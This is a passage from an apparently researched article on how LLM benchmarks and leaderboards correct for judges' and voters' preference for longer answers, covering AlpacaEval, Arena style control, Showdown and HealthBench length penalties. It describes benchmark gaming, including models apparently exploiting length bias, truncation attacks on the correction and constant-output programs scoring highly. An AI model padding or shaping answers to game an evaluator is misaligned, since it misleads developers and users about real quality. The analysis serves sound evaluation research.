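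Other samples give lower figures. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a benchmark built from difficult requests by real users, compared several benchmarks with Arena votes on hard English prompts. For the 14 models with complete data, length control lowered AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation from 0.960 to 0.924. For the top six, it raised the Pearson correlation from 0.865 to 0.892, though six is a very small sample. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found a Spearman correlation of 0.919 for the controlled version on 20 leading models. Models closer in quality are harder to rank, so these results do not contradict the 0.98, but they suggest that it is partly due to the spread of models in the sample. Arena's voters also like long answers, so its uncorrected ranking is an awkward target for a method meant to remove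 the effect of length.

Length control generally raised the scores of proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers. Claude 3 Opus's win rate rose from 29.0 to 40.4 percent, and the June 2023 GPT-4 climbed 20 places on the leaderboard. Open models trained on preferences fell the most. One of them, a version of Mistral tuned by the company Snorkel, averaged 2,616 characters per answer, and its win rate fell from 34.9 to 30.0 percent. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's length bias. This need not have been deliberate, since preference training tends to lengthen answers anyway.

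### Leftover bias or lost content

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still scored eight points below its ordinary ones. The correction may have been too weak to remove all of the judge's bias. But the concise answers may have left out things the user needed, in which case they were worse and a perfect correction would keep the gap. Dubois and colleagues' test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody checked what the concise answers omitted.

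Hu and colleagues' human ratings help a little. They used their own prompts for GPT-4 and calculated the length-controlled rate as well.

| GPT-4 prompt | Length-controlled rate | People, ordinary references | People, length-matched references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 35.2% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 54.1% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 49.4% | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues compare the first two columns, find gaps of 24, 7 and 17 points, and conclude that the controlled rate is unreliable. That seems unfair, because the people behind the second column saw answers of different lengths and could respond to the difference, which is the effect the controlled rate is meant to remove. Length-matched references are a better comparison, and they give gaps of about 6, 2 and 10 points.

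The remaining gaps suggest that the correction went too far and removed some real quality along with the bias. The concise answers had a higher controlled win rate than people gave them. The controlled rate also put the detailed, relevant and logical answers slightly below GPT-4's ordinary ones, while people preferred them to references of similar length.

This is tentative, because the length bands are wide and the matching is only rough. The two methods also measure different things. The controlled rate estimates how a model would do if it wrote as much as the baseline, while matched references test how good its answers are for their length. A model that writes excellent short answers but rambles in long ones should do better against matched references than on the controlled rate.

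### Truncated answers

Any correction that rewards brevity invites people to cheat by deleting text. Dubois and colleagues tried this on their own method by cutting GPT-4 answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length.

A simplified case shows why this works. Suppose the cheat leaves 5 percent of the answers intact and truncates the rest. The intact answers win 80 percent of the time and the truncated ones win 1 percent, so the raw win rate is about 5 percent. Because very short answers almost always lose and answers of normal length usually win, the regression fits best with a large φ and a high θ. Setting the length term to zero then gives a controlled rate of about 80 percent, because the regression attributes the truncated answers' losses to length.

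In the actual experiment, the raw win rate was 3.7 percent, and the controlled rate without regularisation was 25.9 percent. Regularisation penalises large values of φ, so the fitting procedure favours explaining the losses by a low θ, meaning a bad model, and uses length only for what is left over. This reduced the controlled rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw rate, and had no noticeable effect on models that were not gaming the metric.

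Other exploits have nothing to do with length. Researchers have obtained high scores on benchmarks of this kind with programs that return the same uninformative text for every instruction.

### Simpler corrections

Dubois and colleagues compared their regression with two simpler methods that other people had proposed.

The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one on the instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one on those where it is shorter. Both groups count equally whatever their size, so if a model writes the longer answer on 780 of the 805 instructions, the other 25 account for half its score.

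The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions, and a scaled logistic curve worked best.

| Method | Sensitivity to prompts | Gain from truncation | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.0 | 0.94 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 8.5 | 0.98 |
| Length-normalised | 15% | 3.6 | 0.96 |
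| Length-balanced | 15% | 40.8 | 0.95 |

*Gains are in percentage points. Sensitivity is the normalised standard deviation across the concise, standard and verbose prompts.*

The length-balanced rate does worse than the regression on every measure, and truncating answers makes it almost useless. The few good answers left intact only have to be slightly longer than the baseline's to form their own group, which counts for half the score.

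The length-normalised rate is a stronger alternative to the regression. It is harder to manipulate by truncating responses and much easier to calculate. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression partly because its result can still be read as a win rate, whereas after dividing by a function of length, two opponents' scores generally no longer add up to 100 percent. Their choice looks reasonable, but the two methods' correlations, 0.98 and 0.96, differ by half as much as an improvement that was not itself statistically significant.

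### Models that always write more than the baseline

If a model writes far more than the baseline on every instruction, tanh(d / s) is always close to 1, and the length term is effectively another constant alongside θ. A fit with θ = 0 and φ = 1 then predicts the same win rate, about 73 percent, as a fit with θ = 1 and φ = 0. Removing the length term gives a controlled win rate of 50 percent for the first fit and 73 percent for the second. Both fits match the data equally well, but the penalty on φ pushes the result towards the second, which counts the whole advantage as quality.

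Length-controlled win rates rely on a condition that statisticians call positivity, which here means that each model must produce some long and some short answers. AlpacaEval does not check for it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this objection and notes that the problem may have affected one of its own results. After fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, Llama 3 8B wrote 1,883 more characters per answer on average, and its length-controlled win rate looked too high. On MixEval-Hard, which checks answers against known solutions, the best version of that model gained only about 2.5 points. The paper proposes prompting such models for shorter or longer answers to fill the gap in the data.

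Even a model that varies its length can change its score by choosing how much to write. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to obey word limits, and the model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23 and 29 percent as the limits changed. The paper argues that the underlying problem is ambiguity in the request, because an instruction such as "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for a few sentences or several pages.

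Its remedy is to put a word limit in each instruction, set to the length of the shortest of three strong models' answers. An answer over the limit loses automatically. This changed the ranking a good deal. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit 49 percent of the time and won 29.2 percent of comparisons, while Llama 3 70B broke it 10 percent of the time and won 38.5 percent. On ordinary AlpacaEval with length control, GPT-4 Turbo led Llama 3 70B by 55.0 percent to 34.4 percent. A word limit settles how long the answer should be, but the benchmark then measures both answer quality and whether models follow word limits, and a model can be good at only one of these.

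### WildBench and Arena-Hard

Lin and colleagues control for length with a rule instead of a regression. On WildBench's 1,024 tasks, the judge rates each answer against a baseline's as much better (a reward of 1), slightly better (0.5), equal (0), slightly worse (−0.5) or much worse (−1). If the winner is only slightly better and is more than *K* characters longer than the loser, they count the result as a tie. Readers of the leaderboard can choose *K*.

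The rule is easy to understand and avoids the positivity problem because it doesn't require an estimate of how much the judge favors longer responses. But it is crude. When *K* is 500, a slight win counts in full if the winning response is 499 characters longer and not at all if it is 501 characters longer, while a win that the judge rates as large always counts in full. Lin and colleagues recommend 500 because it gave the best agreement with Arena, but the rule barely changed that agreement. Averaged over three baselines, the Pearson correlation across 14 models was 0.976 with the rule and 0.973 without it, and the Spearman correlation was slightly lower with it.

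The WildBench paper also offers evidence that its benchmark is robust to length. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B wrote answers of almost the same length, yet ranked 33rd and 5th out of 40. This shows that length does not decide the ranking by itself, but a judge with a strong preference for length could still produce the same result.

WildBench also describes a problem that length control does not fix. A tuned version of Llama 3 8B had a length-controlled win rate of 44.7 percent on AlpacaEval, ten points above the much larger Llama 3 70B, but WildBench ranked the larger model higher. Lin and colleagues attribute the AlpacaEval result to the benchmark's choice of tasks and its judging prompt.

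Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that Li and colleagues built from 500 difficult Chatbot Arena prompts, uses a method closer to AlpacaEval's. It adds differences in length and in the density of headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model that turns the judge's verdicts into scores.

Li and colleagues measure length differently, as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or about 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 20/60, or about 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two gaps as equal, although one answer in the second pair is twice as long as the other. Li and colleagues also fit one length coefficient for all models instead of one for each. A model that always writes long answers then causes less of a problem, because comparisons involving other models help to set the coefficient. This approach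 assumes that length sways the judge equally whichever model is writing.

They repeated the test of asking models for more detail.

| Model | Raw, standard | Raw, detailed | Controlled, standard | Controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.6 | 80.0 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.5 | 53.5 | 41.7 | 39.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23.1 | 25.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the controlled scores by changing length or formatting. But asking for detail now lowers all three scores by 2 to 4 points, so they still depend on the prompt. The drop for Llama may be noise, since the margins of error for such models on this benchmark are between 2 and 3 points. The other two drops look more like overcorrection, unless the extra detail made the answers worse.

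### Use in 2026

Researchers who develop training methods still report AlpacaEval scores. *SP^2DPO* (January 2026), for example, gives both raw and length-controlled win rates. The benchmark's software has changed little, however. In August 2026, OpenTrain, a site that assesses how easily people can rerun published research code, found that the last update was 358 days old. The benchmark is also less useful for comparing leading models, because its 2023 baseline is too weak to separate them.

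The second version of Arena-Hard includes length control. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (September 2026) used it to test a training method called QGLAS on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On hard prompts, QGLAS raised the score from 15.63 to 20.40. With length control, the scores were 15.03 and 17.30, so the improvement shrank from 4.8 points to 2.3. Training only for quality gave a length-controlled score of 16.60, and two competing methods of controlling length gave 14.07 and 16.93.

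## Controlling for length in rankings built on human votes

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard correct for a judge model's preference for longer answers. Leaderboards built on human votes need a similar correction, because people also tend to choose the longer answer. This correction is harder to check. Dubois and colleagues could compare their corrected AlpacaEval scores with Arena's human ranking, but there is no better ranking to use as a check on Arena's.

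### How people respond to longer answers

Scale AI, which sells training data and model evaluations, runs a leaderboard called Showdown inside its own chat application. The application occasionally shows users two answers to the same message, one from the current model and one from a rival, and hides the models' names until the user votes. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), when one answer was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, the longer one won 67 percent of the time and the shorter one 20 percent. Users can also mark both answers as good or both as bad, which probably accounts for the remaining 13 percent. If so, the longer answer won about 77 percent of the votes that picked a winner.

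These win rates do not isolate the effect of length. Gemini models wrote the longest answers on Showdown, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also led the ranking before any correction, so some long answers may have won because a good model wrote them.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, came closer to isolating length, though they measured trust rather than preference. Three language models answered multiple-choice or trivia questions, then explained each answer in several ways. The explanations expressed low, medium or high confidence and were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or absent, leaving only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Each of 179 participants saw 40 questions, with one version of the explanation for each, and estimated the probability that the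 model was right. Every version gave the same answer to a question, so a longer one could not be more accurate.

People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. The Bayes factor was 25 for the first comparison, meaning the results were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it did not, and above 100 for the second. The extra text did not help people spot mistakes. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants rated the right one higher about 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with none, where guessing would give 50 percent. The data favoured no real difference between the two rates.

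Most participants knew too little to check the answers. In the multiple-choice groups, they kept the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. Visitors to a public leaderboard often can't check the answers either, since people tend to ask questions they cannot answer themselves. They may take length as a sign of competence, although trusting an answer is not quite the same as preferring it.

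### Arena's style control

In August 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This surprised people who had used both. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, suspected that style was responsible. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes a correction that adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the length of the answer in tokens, and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. With length alone, the formula is

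P(A beats B) = logistic(a − b + γ · z)

Here *a* and *b* are again the models' strengths. As on Arena-Hard-Auto, *z* is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, and the coefficient γ is the same for every model. LMSYS also rescales *z* so that γ can be compared with the coefficients of other features. The leaderboard ranks models by strength alone, which is equivalent to setting *z* to zero.

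Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If each feature was rescaled by its standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins about 56 percent of the time. That adds 43 rating points, more than the 25 points between first and eighth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. The same increase in lists adds only about 5 points.

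The coefficients also depend on which features are in the model. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without a length term the list coefficient includes part of the effect of length. Leaving out something else, such as better content, could inflate the length coefficient in the same way.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
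|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

*Overall ranks on Chatbot Arena in August 2024, from LMSYS. Models can share a rank.*

The two small models fell the most. On hard prompts, GPT-4o mini also fell from 4th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 5th to 13th. Claude 3 Opus rose six places overall. Controlling for length alone raised it two places and controlling for formatting alone raised it eight, so formatting mattered more for this model. However, the formatting-only correction also includes some of the effect of length, as the change in the list coefficient shows. The size of a correction depends on both the coefficient and how unusual the model's style is.

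### Arena's current default

Chatbot Arena became a company called LMArena, later renamed Arena. Style control is almost certainly the default on its main text leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the leaderboard for models that search the web went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, because style affected votes differently there. That exception would make little sense if the ordinary formula were the default elsewhere. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

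The original four features are probably still in use, since the changelog records no change to them between July 2025 and October 2026. In May 2026, Arena added two terms, unrelated to style, to correct for effects it found after it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Voters in those comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier part of the conversation came from a model by the same company.

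In an April 2025 analysis, Arena also tried controlling for emoji and tone. A very positive answer beat a neutral one 64 percent of the time, and the correction lowered the standing of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Arena planned to extend the correction to all categories, but the changelog does not mention this extension. Tone is awkward to control for because users sometimes ask for a particular one. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me."

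Other researchers can check how much the correction matters, because LMArena has released its leaderboard code, including the part for style control, and LMArena (2025) published 140,000 conversations with token and formatting counts. LMArena found the style coefficients fairly stable over time.

### Showdown's version

Scale AI also adds style features to the Bradley-Terry model, but it uses the difference in token counts without dividing it by the total. The other features are the differences in the number of formatting elements and in loading time. A separate term accounts for any advantage or disadvantage of being the model the user was already talking to.

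| Model | No control | Length | Formatting | Loading time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

*Ranks on Showdown in September 2025, from Scale AI.*

A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th after length control, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 5th to 10th. OpenAI's o3 rose from 9th to 5th under formatting control, because it often returned plain text in an application that displays formatting.

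Scale AI concludes that a bias towards longer answers partly explains the Gemini models' original ranks. The fall in rank alone does not prove this, because the models would also have fallen if the extra length came from more useful material.

Loading time raises the same problem. Users preferred slower answers, and Scale AI suggests that a wait may imply careful thought, or that some unmeasured factor may explain the pattern. Controlling for loading time alone dropped the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, from 2nd to 7th. But thinking takes time, and the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on Showdown's harder prompts. Some of the effect that the regression attributes to loading time may therefore come from better answers.

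### Confounder or mediator

LMSYS calls length a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator. A confounder is a third factor that affects both the cause being studied and the outcome. For example, if doctors give a drug mostly to young patients, who are more likely to recover anyway, researchers who ignore age will attribute some of the benefit of youth to the drug. Adjusting for age corrects this mistake and lets them measure the drug's own effect on recovery.

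A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. If a drug helps patients recover partly by lowering their blood pressure, then blood pressure is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes that part of the drug's effect. This is a mistake if the question is whether the drug works, but it makes sense if the question is whether the drug also helps in other ways.

On a leaderboard, the choice of model is the cause and the vote is the outcome. Arena picks the models before they respond, so length cannot affect which model answers. Length is a mediator because the model affects the length and the length affects the vote. LMSYS might reply that its real interest is the effect of content, and that a developer's training choices can affect both content and length. LMSYS itself says that the definition of a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

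The regressions are nearly the same whether length is called a confounder or a mediator, but the scores mean different things. If length is a confounder, the unadjusted ranking is wrong. If it is a mediator, the two rankings measure different things. The unadjusted ranking estimates how often people choose a model's answers as it normally writes them, and the adjusted ranking estimates how often they would choose them if both answers were the same length. Someone who will use a model as it comes may care more about the unadjusted ranking, though it still includes any bias in the votes. A developer who can easily change how much the model writes may care more about the adjusted one.

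Neither version of the regression measures content, which also affects length because covering more points usually takes more words. LMSYS acknowledges that content can affect length, giving the example of a worked explanation that makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. When good content makes an answer longer, the regression attributes some of the content's value to length.

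### How the adjustment can remove quality

Suppose model A's answers average 300 words and model B's average 200, and both vary from one request to the next. When their answers are equally long, each model wins half the votes. Every extra 50 words raises an answer's log odds of winning by 0.2, so model A's 100 extra words give it an average advantage of 0.4, and it wins about 60 percent of the time. Two very different situations could produce these votes.

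| | Extra text is useful | Extra text is padding |
|---|---|---|
| Average words, A and B | 300 and 200 | 300 and 200 |
| Average useful points, A and B | 6 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| What voters respond to | Useful points | Length |
| A's win rate | 60% | 60% |
| A's win rate after length control | 50% | 50% |
| A's win rate if only useful points counted | 60% | 50% |

In the first case, each useful point takes 50 words and voters do not care about length. Length still predicts their votes perfectly because it is proportional to the number of points. The regression therefore attributes the better model's whole advantage to length and scores the models as equal, which makes a correct ranking wrong. In the second case, the two models make the same points and voters prefer longer answers, so the same adjustment gives the right result.

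The two cases have the same lengths and votes, so no regression on those numbers can distinguish them, however many votes it uses.

In practice, variation in length is more likely to come from a mix of useful points and padding. Suppose voters care only about useful points, but half the variation in length from one request to the next comes from padding that they ignore. Length is then a less reliable guide to the number of points, and its coefficient falls by about half. The adjustment removes about half of model A's real advantage and leaves it with a win rate of around 55 percent.

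A single coefficient also averages over requests and people. Arena's exception for search suggests that the effect of style varies by type of request, and some people surely want shorter answers than others do. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, calculated separate rankings for 115 frequent Arena voters and compared them with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.43 with one rating method and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry. This is weak evidence that tastes differ so much, because voters averaged 59 requests each, spread over 20 models, which leaves only about six comparisons per model. Even voters with identical tastes would produce quite different rankings from so little data. Gârbacea and colleagues also did not measure how much each voter liked long answers.

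### Possible remedies

LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomised trials of length and formatting. In the simplest version, a model would be told at random to be brief or detailed before it answers. Length would no longer depend on the request or the choice of model, but it would still depend on content, because a model told to be brief usually leaves things out. Arena's 2025 analysis of tone was still observational, and its changelog to October 2026 lists no length trial.

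A stricter experiment would change the length of an answer and keep its content the same. Steyvers and colleagues partly did this by fixing the answer and varying the explanation, but the longer explanations still contained more reasons. Another option is to have a model rewrite an answer in more or fewer words without adding or removing any points, then ask people to vote on the two versions. Such rewriting is hard to do well, as the failed expansions in Soumik's judge tests showed.

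Rewriting an answer to change its length can also change its tone, clarity or formatting, so comparing a rewritten answer with an untouched one partly measures the rewriter's style. It would be fairer to compare two rewrites of the same answer, one longer and one shorter, since both would share that style. Someone would still need to check that both versions kept all the original points.

Causal reward modelling tries to train a reward model that gives two answers the same score if they differ only in length, while still giving credit for extra content. Scale AI cites related work on reward models that correct for length or take a preference for length as a separate input. Such a model could score the answers on a leaderboard, but training it requires pairs that differ only in length, which brings back the difficulty with rewriting. If longer answers in the training data are usually better,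 removing everything correlated with length will also remove some quality.

### Whether an imperfect adjustment is better than none

Leaving the votes unadjusted also rests on an assumption, that voters have no bias towards length. A partly wrong adjustment may still produce a more accurate ranking than no adjustment.

Suppose the length coefficient is the sum of two parts: *b*, the voters' bias towards length itself, and *c*, the average value of the content that comes with extra length. Model A's answers are on average *D* longer than model B's. The unadjusted ranking then overrates model A by *b · D* relative to model B, while the fully adjusted ranking underrates it by *c · D*, so the adjusted ranking is more accurate if *b* is larger than *c*.

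Nobody has measured that share for Arena or Showdown. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that *b* is above zero, because people trusted longer explanations that did not help them judge the answers, but they do not show how large *b* is in votes between two different answers.

One cautious option is to subtract half of the length effect. For two models whose answers differ in length by one standard deviation, the full correction is about 43 points using LMSYS's coefficient. If bias could explain none, some or all of that effect, correcting fully or not at all could be wrong by as much as 43 points, while correcting by half could be wrong by at most about 22. Averaging a model's scores with and without style control roughly does this, though Arena's published style-controlled scores also correct for formatting.

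If one model leads another both with and without length control, it will also lead with any partial correction in between, apart from statistical noise. In LMSYS's data, the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT ranked first either way. On Showdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above GPT-5 Chat without length control and below it with control, so their order depends on how much of the length effect is bias. This reasoning fails if longer answers tend to have worse content, for example because models ramble on questions they cannot answer. In that case *c* is negative, the coefficient understates the bias, and even the full adjustment is too small.

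The adjustment also changes what developers gain from longer answers. Without it, padding raises a model's rating by *b* for each unit of length. With the full adjustment, padding still gains *b* from votes, but the correction subtracts *b + c*, so padding lowers the rating whenever *c* is positive. Useful content raises the rating only if it is worth more per unit of length than the average content of longer answers.

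## Length penalties in rubric scoring

A rubric grades one answer at a time, so evaluators can't correct for length by comparing two answers as if they were equally long. On HealthBench, its test of how well models answer health questions, OpenAI instead deducts points for every character above a fixed length. Developers of medical models have begun to copy this method. The deduction is large enough to reverse rankings, so setting it too high or too low could rank models incorrectly.

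### How extra text earns points

In HealthBench, the model writes the next reply in each of 5,000 conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria, with positive points for things a good reply should contain and negative points for mistakes. A grader model decides which criteria a reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) set out this rule in *MDIA* for a system they tested on a later version of HealthBench.

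Suppose the positive criteria for a conversation add up to 40 points and a reply earns 24 of them, for a score of 60 percent. The model could add a 500-character paragraph with a 20 percent chance of meeting another 5-point criterion and a 2 percent chance of making a mistake that loses 8 points. On average, the paragraph adds 0.20 × 5 − 0.02 × 8 = 0.84 points, which raises the score by 2.1 percentage points.

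The grader in this example marks every criterion correctly and has no preference for long text. Longer responses can still score higher, because each added paragraph is another chance to meet a criterion and loses no points if it meets none. A model without knowledge of the rubric's criteria should therefore keep writing until mistakes become likely, and models trained on rubric scores do tend to write more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July 2026, gives these extra chances as a reason to adjust for length, but acknowledges that the additional material may be valuable.

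### OpenAI's formula

The adjustment is a straight line:

adjusted score = raw score − rate × (characters − 2,000)

Answers longer than 2,000 characters lose points and shorter ones gain them, at a rate that depends on the version of the test. Only the final answer counts towards the length.

| Test | Contents | Points per 500 characters |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 conversations | 2.99 |
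| HealthBench Hard | 1,000 difficult ones from the same set | 3.92 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 3,671 from the same set, graded only on broad criteria | 0.20 |
| HealthBench Professional | 525 cases from clinicians' conversations | 1.47 |

The rate for HealthBench is 15 times the rate for Consensus, although the Consensus conversations are a subset of HealthBench's 5,000 and models' answers to them are about the same length. The difference must therefore come mostly from the criteria. Consensus has 34 broad criteria, and recent OpenAI models score about 95 percent, so longer answers can add little to their scores.

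The formula reverses the order of two OpenAI models on HealthBench. GPT-5.1 had a raw score of 64.2 and averaged 4,222 characters per response, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, had a raw score of 55.6 and averaged 1,764.

- GPT-5.1: 64.2 − 2.99 × (4,222 − 2,000) / 500 = 64.2 − 13.3 = 50.9
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 55.6 − 2.99 × (1,764 − 2,000) / 500 = 55.6 + 1.4 = 57.0

With the length adjustment, GPT-5.1's 8.6-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol becomes a 6.1-point deficit. Almost all of the change comes from the penalty on GPT-5.1 rather than the bonus for GPT-5.6 Sol.

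Subtracting one model's formula from the other's shows what the result depends on:

difference in adjusted scores = difference in raw scores − rate × difference in characters

The 2,000-character reference length doesn't affect rankings, even though it is the same for a yes-or-no question and a request for a discharge summary. Setting a separate reference length for every question would also leave the order unchanged, because all the models answer the same questions. The penalty rate, however, can change the order. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol would tie at about 1.75 points per 500 characters, so their order reverses at HealthBench's rate of 2.99 but would not at Professional's rate of 1.47.

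### Seven OpenAI models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same four rates. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results on 22 September 2026 after finding a misconfiguration in the original runs, and the table gives the corrected figures.

| Model | HealthBench, raw | Characters | Adjusted | Professional, raw | Characters | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 3,616 | 46.2 |
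| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 3,400 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 3,308 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |

Whether OpenAI's models have improved on HealthBench since GPT-5 depends on the length penalty. Astra's raw score is 6.2 points below GPT-5's, but its length-adjusted score is 0.6 points above. The two would tie at a penalty rate of about 2.71, so a rate a tenth lower than OpenAI's would put GPT-5 ahead. OpenAI thinks HealthBench is close to the point where noise hides differences between leading models, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead.

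The Professional results are much easier to interpret. Astra has both the highest raw score of the seven and the shortest answers, so it ranks first without a length penalty and with any penalty on longer answers. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher than GPT-5.5 with shorter answers.

Figures for Anthropic's models are harder to interpret because they often come without response lengths. Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications, lists adjusted Professional scores of 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, next to an Astra score of 63.4 that predates OpenAI's correction. The adjusted scores alone don't show whether the newer Claude gave worse answers or answers of the same quality that were about 1,460 characters longer.

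### KMed-31B's fall from first to third

KMed-31B is a medical model that the Korean company NAVER built from Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. Its developers compared it with three other models using OpenAI's rates. They used GPT-5-mini as the grader and switched off the models' reasoning stage.

| Model | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
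| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 | 18.5 | 37.9 | 34.2 |

KMed-31B ranked first on HealthBench Hard before the length adjustment and third after it. The scores imply that its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its improvement over Gemma fell from 18.9 points to 6.8 after the adjustment.

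This reversal is more certain than Astra's lead over GPT-5. KMed-31B would fall behind GPT-5.6 Sol at any penalty above about 0.7 points per 500 characters, and OpenAI's penalty for Hard is 3.92. The order of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on Professional is less certain, because they would tie at a penalty of about 1.2, fairly close to the actual 1.47. Reporting these break-even penalties next to an adjusted ranking would show readers how far to trust the ranking.

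### MeditronFO with two different rates

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained six open models on medical questions and answers, most of them synthetic. Afterwards, all six scored higher on HealthBench and wrote longer answers. As a check, the researchers applied a penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters, taken from OpenAI's evaluation software. They used the full HealthBench, for which OpenAI's system cards list a rate of 2.99; the 1.47 rate is for HealthBench Professional.

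For Apertus-70B, the largest of the six models, whether training improved the adjusted score depends on the penalty rate. Before adjustment, the original model scored 39.4 with 3,250 characters per answer, and the trained model scored 49.3 with 5,061. At a rate of 1.47, the adjusted scores are 35.7 and 40.3, a gain of 4.6 points. At a rate of 2.99, they are 31.9 and 31.0, a loss of 0.9 points.

| Model | Raw gain | Extra characters | Gain at 1.47, as published | Gain at 2.99, recalculated |
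|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 10.0 | 1,810 | 4.6 | −0.9 |
| Apertus-8B | 16.1 | 3,380 | 6.1 | −4.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.0 | 2,030 | 9.1 | 2.9 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 3.5 | 2,301 | −3.3 | −10.3 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 15.3 | 2,509 | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.8 | 760 | −1.4 | −3.7 |

At the lower rate, four of the six models improved. At the higher rate only OLMo clearly did, and EuroLLM-9B stayed about level.

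OpenAI uses the higher rate for this test, but it may not suit this experiment either. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues graded answers with Gemma 4 31B, whereas the original grader was GPT-4.1. They compared the two graders on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with published scores. Gemma's scores were 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's on the full test and 11.6 points higher on Hard, but 6.4 points lower on Consensus. A grader that accepts specific criteria more readily may also give more credit for extra text, in which case even 2.99 would be too low. Testing this would require measuring how length affects scores when Gemma is the grader.

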